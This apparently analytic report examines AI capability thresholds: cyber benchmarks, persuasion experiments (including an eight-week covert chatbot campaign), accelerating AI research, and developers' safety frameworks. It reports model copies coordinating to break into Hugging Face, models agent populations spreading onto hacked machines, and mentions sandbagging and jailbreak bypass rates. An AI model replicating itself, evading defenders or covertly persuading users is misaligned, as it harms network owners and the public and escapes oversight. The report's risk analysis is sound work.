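The skills behind these results had been improving for years, which supports the view that the climb was gradual. The Frontier Model Forum argues that recent models' cyber abilities are in line with long-term trends. It cites a forecast from early 2025 that scores on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60 to 87 percent in a year, which proved roughly right. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could already find and exploit serious unknown flaws in several real systems. Astra did this more often and against better-protected products.

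But no one could have used a forecast of bug-fixing scores to predict when a model would first take over a network. Cyber skills also improved less evenly than a long-term trend suggests. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of faster growth. Irregular found GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, so the gain before Astra's was small.

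Astra probably continued a trend of improvement that had recently sped up, and its effect on complete attacks seems to have been abrupt. Many of the largest gains were on tests where Sol sometimes succeeded. Success rates change fastest in the middle of the S-curve, so a fairly ordinary gain in skill could have produced some of those gains. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% between one OpenAI model and the next. That result shows a sudden change in what the model can do to one kind of network under test conditions, and how much harm follows depends on who is defending the network.

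### What could limit the harm

A long chain also gives defenders many places to break it. Halving the attacker's chance of success at one unavoidable step halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Repeated attempts can cancel much of that gain, so it matters whether defenders notice the failures. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, an attacker who can keep trying will almost certainly get in eventually. If defenders notice half of the failures and shut the attacker out for good when they do, the chance of ever getting in drops to about 46 percent, or to 30 percent if they notice every failure.

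Current models may be weakest at avoiding detection. Irregular's tests of this skill showed no real improvement from Sol to Astra. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, also found that agents left warning signs when they faced defences, and that their results varied widely between runs. AISI's test of Mythos Preview did not penalise setting off alarms, so it could not show how the model would perform against a monitored network. This limit is in the models, though, so a later release could remove it.

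Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. In one AISI project, a model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. The search cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route. Once defenders fix a flaw like this, no attacker can use it, however capable their model.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until people install the fix, and patching was already the bottleneck after Mythos Preview's search for flaws. A published fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests almost exactly this situation by giving the model the fix and asking for an exploit, and Astra got full marks. Defenders also have to watch for attacks. SecurityBrief reports that leading models fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders in a benchmark from Simbian,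 which has a commercial interest in AI security.

Attackers need more than hacking skill. AISI's early ranges gave the model network access at the start, but a real attacker would have to obtain it. A criminal also has to turn stolen data into money, and sabotaging a power station takes knowledge of its equipment as well as its computers. These requirements could keep harm low even after break-ins become easy. They protect less against crimes that work at small scale, since attackers can make up for a low profit per victim by attacking more victims.

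Developers' safeguards can also keep most attackers from using a capable model, though repeated attempts make these safeguards less effective too. On OpenAI's set of prompts designed to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for cyber help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If attempts were independent, ten different prompts to Astra would still have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI has other safeguards, including automatic monitors and tighter limits on suspicious accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepts these restrictions will block some legitimate work on fixing flaws.

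Such restrictions mainly delay access to these capabilities. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer can't withdraw it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new ranges. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range.

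If that gap holds, defenders have about half a year to prepare for each new level of capability. Organisations that patch quickly and watch their networks could use the time well, while others may still have the weaknesses that Mythos Preview exploited in April. The risk to a single network may jump when a model can complete every step of an attack. These jumps would come at different times for different networks, starting with the worst-defended, so total harm could rise more gradually.

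## Persuasion and its diminishing returns

Persuasion has no obvious point at which it starts to work, because an argument that fails to convert someone can still shift their opinion a little, whereas a cyberattack that stalls partway usually achieves nothing. Researchers have also measured the effect of model size in people more directly for persuasion than for any other dangerous capability, because they can randomly assign volunteers to different models and compare their opinions afterwards. These experiments show diminishing returns to size, but other factors also affect how many people a model persuades, and some of them show no sign of levelling off.

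### Single messages

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 US adults in April and May 2024. The smallest model had 70 million parameters. The largest were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which led the field at the time but are now several generations old. Most participants read one message of 150 to 250 words, written by a model or a person, that argued for a position on one of ten policy issues. A control group read no message.

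A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points (95 percent interval 4.1 to 7.5). Across the models tested, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points (1.5 to 4.3), but most of that gain came from increases in size among the smaller models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly outperformed the human writers. An S-curve near its top fitted the results best. On that curve, a model ten times larger than the largest tested would gain less than 1 point, and a model a hundred times larger would gain about 1.25.

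The likely reason is that the leading models' messages were already competent. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each model out of 3 for writing legibly, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. Models that scored 2 or less persuaded nobody, while persuasiveness climbed steeply between 2.5 and 3. The leading models already had full marks. This analysis was exploratory and can't prove the cause, but it suggests that larger models gained mainly by making fewer basic mistakes, and that by 2024 the best models made almost none.

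### Conversations

A conversation gives a model more ways to persuade, because it can answer objections and keep adding arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more. The experiments ended in May 2025, so these models, which went up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, are also dated.

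| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 3.50 | p < 0.001 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (Llama models) | 2.32 | p < 0.001 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

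Returns to computing power diminish in persuasion too. Persuasiveness rises by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, so a developer would need about 160 times as much to match the improvement between two versions of GPT-4o, which came from post-training (the training that follows pretraining). Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable benefit from size among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways (0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85).

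Small models can also catch up with larger ones. In one experiment, a chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and it sent the one that a separate model predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which is roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A policy that used training computation to decide which models to test for persuasion would miss a system like this.

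The most persuasive methods worked largely by putting more checkable claims into the conversation, and they often made those claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. About 30 percent of the most persuasive combination's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent for the average one.

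### Newer models and expert persuaders

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that models are still becoming more persuasive as they become more capable. In two experiments with 19,145 people, they tested seven models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. On one immigration policy, a conversation with a model raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Earlier work in a similar setting had found no significant difference between older models and human campaign material.

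However, the videos lasted a minute at most, while the conversations usually ran to seven turns, so the models had more time to make their case. Persuasiveness also didn't closely follow general capability. Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it was the least persuasive model in the second experiment. The effects of prompting were also less predictable than the 2025 results suggested. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its persuasive effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, although the same prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive.

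Even if the returns to size are small, models can be more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more (3.1 to 6.1).

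Debaters coached on the models' methods still trailed the models by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to write about 50 words at a time and wait about 90 seconds before each reply (a difference of 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). These limits also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The models' advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much they can say in the time available.

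Models also did better when real money was at stake. People chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, then could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model increased it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). All these conversations took place by text, which suits a model that can write 300 words in a second, so canvassers might do better in person.

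Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part in a study and the researchers chose the topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued its case only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. In the study, 3,160 registered voters in three US states used a general-purpose assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four ordinary weeks, the assistant spent eight weeks covertly arguing against some participants' views on universal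 basic income. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (−1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for covert persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

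Limited reach explains part of this tenfold gap. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But among people who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

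Weaker arguments and fading effects probably account for much of the rest. In a typical covert conversation, the assistant wrote 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some covert arguments were weeks old by the time of the survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the day before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, although these people may have differed from the others in other ways.

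A company could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, participants were more likely to feel the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### What levels off

The effect of a single message levelled off first, probably because the leading models already wrote competent ones. Conversations left more room for improvement, but people can read only so much. In the debating experiments, the model wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation. Tripling that would mean more than 20 minutes of reading, so a model would soon have to become more persuasive per word. People's resistance may set another limit. In the covert experiment, participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations offered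 the fewest, but their opinions didn't move any further.

The total effect also depends on how many people a model reaches:

people moved = users × share reached × shift among those reached

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users. If a covert campaign reached half of them and shifted 2 percent of those, as the estimates from the covert experiment roughly imply, it would move 100,000 people. An open campaign with a 21-point effect would initially move about as many if one user in twenty took part. Doubling the number of participants would help as much as doubling the model's persuasiveness, and might be much easier.

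A campaign could afford far more conversations by using a model instead of canvassers, even if the model were no more persuasive. At the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers, a ten-minute conversation costs about £23. A model uses a few thousand tokens for the same conversation, which probably costs pennies. The campaign's main difficulty would be getting people to take part. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, only about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

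Personalisation has added less persuasive power than many people feared. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that tailoring GPT-4's messages to individuals made no significant difference to how persuasive they were. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage over a generic message. The 0.43-point gain in the conversation study suggests the benefit is real but small. Those experiments gave models only a few facts about each person, so a chatbot with years of information about someone might do better.

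Small shifts can still have large consequences because elections are all-or-nothing. A side with 49.6 percent of the vote wins a two-way contest if it gains half a point. If both sides use equally good models, their efforts may largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

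Developers have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs in a system of capability thresholds. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would rely instead on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected.

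OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but it was still applying the 2025 version in September, when it classified Astra as Critical for cyberattack. But persuasion has returned in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. That framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. It defines three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

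By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still includes manipulation among its misuse risks. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the threshold as exploratory. The company tests models on human participants, measuring how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to.

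The definition sets no minimum size for a "substantial" change, and the covert experiment shows how much a finding of substantial change could depend on the test. The assistant in that experiment moved opinion by about 1 point in eight weeks, but its underlying models had large effects when Velez and colleagues tested them in single open conversations. This supports OpenAI's view that how people use a model matters more than its test score.

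Monitoring also has gaps, because a developer can watch conversations on its own servers but not those on a downloaded model, such as the small Llama that matched GPT-4o. Testing each release on people could also catch a sudden gain, like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o, before millions of people use the new model.

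## Feedback loops in AI research and replication

The results of AI research can help with the next round of research. Similarly, AI agents that break into a computer can use it to run more agents. By contrast, a chatbot that changes one person's mind gets no better at changing the next person's. Feedback loops are the best reason to expect a sudden jump in risk, because a small change in capability can determine whether growth dies out or builds on itself.

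Epidemics work this way, and the critical value is one new infection per case. Suppose 100 people have a disease. If each case infects 0.9 others on average, there are about 12 new cases in the 20th round of infection, and the outbreak is ending. If each case infects 1.1 others, there are about 670, and the number keeps rising. Raising the average from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the outbreak somewhat larger, but it still ends, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 makes the disease spread until people become immune or change their behaviour.

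### When AI improves AI research

A simple model shows how the same thing could happen in AI research. Let A be the quality of a developer's software, so that A = 2 means the developer gets from its chips what used to take twice as many. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling A doubles the amount of research it does each month. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Let r be the number of times A doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. The growth rate of A is then

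g = g₀ × A^(1 − 1/r)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start, when A = 1. The critical value is r = 1, at which better AI researchers exactly make up for harder ideas and growth stays steady. Above it, growth speeds up as A rises, and below it, growth slows down. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of A | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
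|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 7.1 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| Fifth | 12 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| Tenth | 29 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| First ten together | 12.3 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

With r = 1.25, the doublings get so short that A becomes infinite in just under four years. That can't happen, so some limit that the model leaves out, such as the physics of chips, would have to slow growth before then.

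Passing the critical value would be hard to notice at the time. The second doubling takes 6.2 months with r = 0.95 and 5.8 months with r = 1.05. Nobody could detect that difference in real data, although progress keeps slowing in the first case and keeps speeding up in the second. Experts also disagree about how strong the effect would be. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that some economic models predict automated research would compress many years of progress into months, but that people differ widely over what the current measurements imply.

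### When agents add more agents

Many copies of an unreleased OpenAI model worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems. They set up a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure, where they shared the weaknesses they had found and coordinated their attacks. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) work out when a group like this could start to grow by itself, for instance by installing downloadable models on hacked computers.

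In their model, N agents try to gain access to more computing power. If they succeed, which happens with probability p, they add κ new agents for each existing one. Meanwhile a fraction μ of the agents drop out, because defenders shut them down or their computing budget runs out. The expected change in the population over one period is

N × (κp − μ)

The population grows if p is greater than μ/κ. When agents work alone, p depends only on how capable each one is, so a small group and a large one either both grow or both shrink. When they share discoveries and divide up the search, p rises with the size of the group:

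p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of size N₀ that somebody has tested, and β measures how much extra agents help. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time, the population needs 20 percent to hold steady, and β is 0.035, which means that doubling the group removes about 2.4 percent of the remaining failures. The critical population is

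16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

Suppose also that each success adds one agent for every two, and that a tenth of the agents drop out in each period.

| Agents | Chance of success | Change per period |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −5% |
| 463 | 20% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 22% | +1% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +4% |

In some species, a population that falls below a certain size dies out. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect, after the biologist Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

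Small changes in success and removal rates can change the critical population a lot. If better models raised the success rate of the 16 agents from 10 to 12 percent, the critical population would fall from 463 to about 240. If defenders removed 12.5 percent of agents per period instead of 10 percent, it would rise to about 2,900. Capability could therefore improve gradually for a long time without consequence, until the critical population dropped below the number of agents somebody was already running.

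A safety test on 16 agents would show a shrinking population and would not reveal this. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cyber tasks cover at most 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled settings and measuring how their success changes.

The evidence for this threshold is much weaker than the mathematics. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and chose the numbers for illustration. Nobody has measured β for agents trying to replicate. The model also assumes that agents never run short of machines to take over and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. If defenders notice large populations sooner, μ rises with N, and the population might stop growing at a modest size or never take off.

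### Compute, experiments and judgement

The research loop has bottlenecks too. Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power, and cleverer researchers don't have more of it. Suppose research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of computing power (a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights). With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the labour multiplies effort by only 1.4. This raises the critical value of r in the model above from 1 to 2. The run with r = 1.25, which went to infinity in four years, now slows down, with each doubling taking 23 percent longer than the last.

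Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same assumption to estimate how much AI must help researchers for overall progress to double. Some progress comes from bigger training runs, so progress from better methods has to be perhaps two to three times as fast. Squaring this to allow for the computing bottleneck gives four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which raises the estimate to about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models.

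Cotra concludes from this that AI is already helping researchers enormously. The calculation also implies that the bottleneck could be strong, since ten times the labour would only double progress. But the calculation depends heavily on the equal weighting. If labour had a weight of 0.7, the step that gives four to nine would give 2.7 to 4.8.

People who expect faster growth can reply that the bottleneck eases as software improves. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a given model, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. This would bring the critical value of r back towards 1. Such savings help less with ideas that only work, or only fail, at the scale of the largest models, because researchers must test those with very large training runs.

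Human judgement may be a harder limit. Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage in choosing problems and knowing which results to trust. If such choices make up 5 percent of the work, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 20 times. But Anthropic also argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which needs few brilliant ideas. Even a limit of 20 times would allow a great deal of acceleration.

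Models may also acquire judgement. Anthropic selected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour, and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. The comparison is unfair to the researchers because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly. The improvement between the two models in under six months is more informative than either score.

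Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code still needed the same amount of that work, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code they produced. Thomas Kwa of METR uses this kind of reasoning to estimate how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. The eightfold increase is evidence against such a strict bottleneck, but faster coding also lets people try ideas they would once have dropped, so the extra code may be worth much less than the old.

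### Is AI research speeding up?

Progress may have sped up before for other reasons. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which could explain the acceleration even if AI systems didn't help with the research.

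Anthropic's own measurements show AI taking over parts of AI research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's merged code. Its success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks was 76 percent, as judged by another copy of Claude, which was 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Anthropic also had a group of agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

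None of this proves that the models themselves are improving faster. METR investigated that question at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The arrival of the first reasoning models can't easily explain the difference, because they were already included in the earlier period, which began in March 2024.

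*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

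Part of the acceleration is invisible from outside. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but the public models alone could fit that pattern, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders also can't see the reasons for the 80 percent estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, although METR took no payment for the work and was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

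Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the loop has passed its critical value. A large one-off boost to research effort would also double the pace for a while, until the growing difficulty of finding new ideas offset the gain. If r is above its critical value, the pace should keep rising even while staff and computing power grow no faster than before. One year of data is too little to show this. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence that the pace will keep rising.

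### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets a capability threshold for automated AI research. The company can meet it through substitution or acceleration.

Models pass the substitution test if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those people cost $500 million a year, models that did all their work for $2.5 billion a year would pass. A model could therefore pass because it became cheaper to run, without any gain in skill.

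Anthropic tracks this partly with CoBench, a test in which models try to find the root cause of problems that its staff have already solved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the scores from the company's August report. Mythos Preview got 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 got 50.3 percent and an unreleased model called Model 2 got 62.8 percent, compared with the 85 percent that Anthropic would expect from a full substitute. On an S-curve with a = 1, Model 2 must still gain nearly four times as much as it gained over Mythos Preview. The true multiple is probably higher, because Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowered that model's score. Diagnosing a known problem is also easier than deciding which problem to work on.

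Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which is about a month of progress. A general index can apparently miss a large gain in the skills that matter most for the feedback loop.

Waiting until AI fully replaces human researchers would be risky even with a perfect test, because research might already go up to ten times faster when people still do a tenth of the work.

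The acceleration test requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase. In the policy's example, normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power per year, so twice that rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the rate of progress, since progress also depends on other things.

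Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of AI progress as an early warning. The danger it has in mind is a year of progress equivalent to having between a thousand and ten billion times as much computing power. On the example baseline in Anthropic's policy, that is about three to ten times the normal rate. METR's central estimate is already about twice the normal rate, and METR would not be surprised by three times.

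The acceleration test may also come too late, because developers can observe faster progress only after they have built the better models, when the loop may be well under way. If confirming a doubling takes a year of data, the company will have made two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate by then. The word "expect" allows an earlier decision, but that decision rests on forecasts, which can be badly wrong. Mowshowitz cites Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known researcher who had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

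The events of 2026 show how hard it is to apply a threshold of exactly a twofold speedup. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it "plausible" in the private version of the same document that the factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Cotra judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it, while the company said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the later filing that Zinner describes,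 the company said it had met it.

An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether the true figure is above 2, and more data would arrive only as the models improved further. Anthropic can still reduce the harm from recognizing the threshold late by preparing safeguards in advance. For this threshold, it plans much stronger security research, logs of all critical development work that AI would search for signs of sabotage, and outside review of its risk reports. Its policy also allows for adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. These could use quantities that change before the pace of progress does, such as how much of the research Anthropic's staff still direct themselves.

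## How safety frameworks set and test thresholds

To apply a threshold, a developer has to turn a concern about harm into a criterion it can test a model against. The leading developers follow similar steps in much the same order. They choose a harm, describe the capability that would make it much more likely, pick tests, allow a margin for error, decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and strengthen safeguards if it has. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other features that many policies share, such as conditions for halting development and a procedure for updating the policy.

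### Choosing a harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. OpenAI must see a plausible route from the capability to severe harm and be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, beyond what people could cause with only the tools available around 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement qualify.

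The last criterion favours including sudden risks over harms that build up slowly enough to correct, which may be one reason OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. The framework sets no thresholds for nuclear weapons, partly because building one requires fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge, which are hard to obtain. OpenAI also can't fully study the risk without access to classified information, and it lists the subject for further research.

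OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, sets a much lower bar. It covers any single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people with a model's help would count there, but would fall short of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework.

### Putting the capability into words

Developers then describe what a model must be able to do to reach a threshold. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI has two levels for each risk, High and Critical. High means a significant increase in an existing danger, and Critical means a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

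| Developer and area | What crosses the line | Decisive words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known biological and chemical weapons | Aiding people with basic technical backgrounds | "significantly help" |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry (High) | Aiding novices in making known threats | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry (Critical) | Enabling an expert to develop a new threat, or making a threat without human help | "highly dangerous novel threat vector" |
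| OpenAI, AI research (High) | Being as useful as an engineer assisting every researcher | "highly performant mid-career" |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation | Changing people's beliefs and behaviour when misused | "systematically and substantially" |

None of these phrases contains a number. If a model raised a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 to 2 percent, the danger from novices would double, but 98 percent of them would still fail, so careful people could disagree about whether the help was "significant". The Carnegie Endowment's example of a tripwire is more precise because it specifies a 10 percent chance of success and a $50,000 budget, but nobody can safely measure whether a model has reached it.

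OpenAI's biology threshold measures assistance against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. This shows gradual increases that comparing each model only with the previous one could miss. If each new model gave 20 percent more help than the last, no single comparison would look alarming, but after five generations the help would be about 2.5 times what it was at the start.

A model can cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator" because the company could confirm it only after months of very fast progress. A superhuman research agent would also cross the threshold and could give earlier warning. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only a doubling of the pace, so the two companies could reach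 different conclusions from the same evidence.

A threshold that includes a number can still be ambiguous. In the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, one threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in capabilities. In May, it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, in effect since July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

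### Testing with a margin

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It can follow up with slower and more expensive work, such as attacks by human experts, outside evaluations or laboratory studies. To try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, testers use a version that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find better techniques. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI can assume it is more capable than the tests show.

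Tests can easily underestimate a model's capabilities. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, but it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

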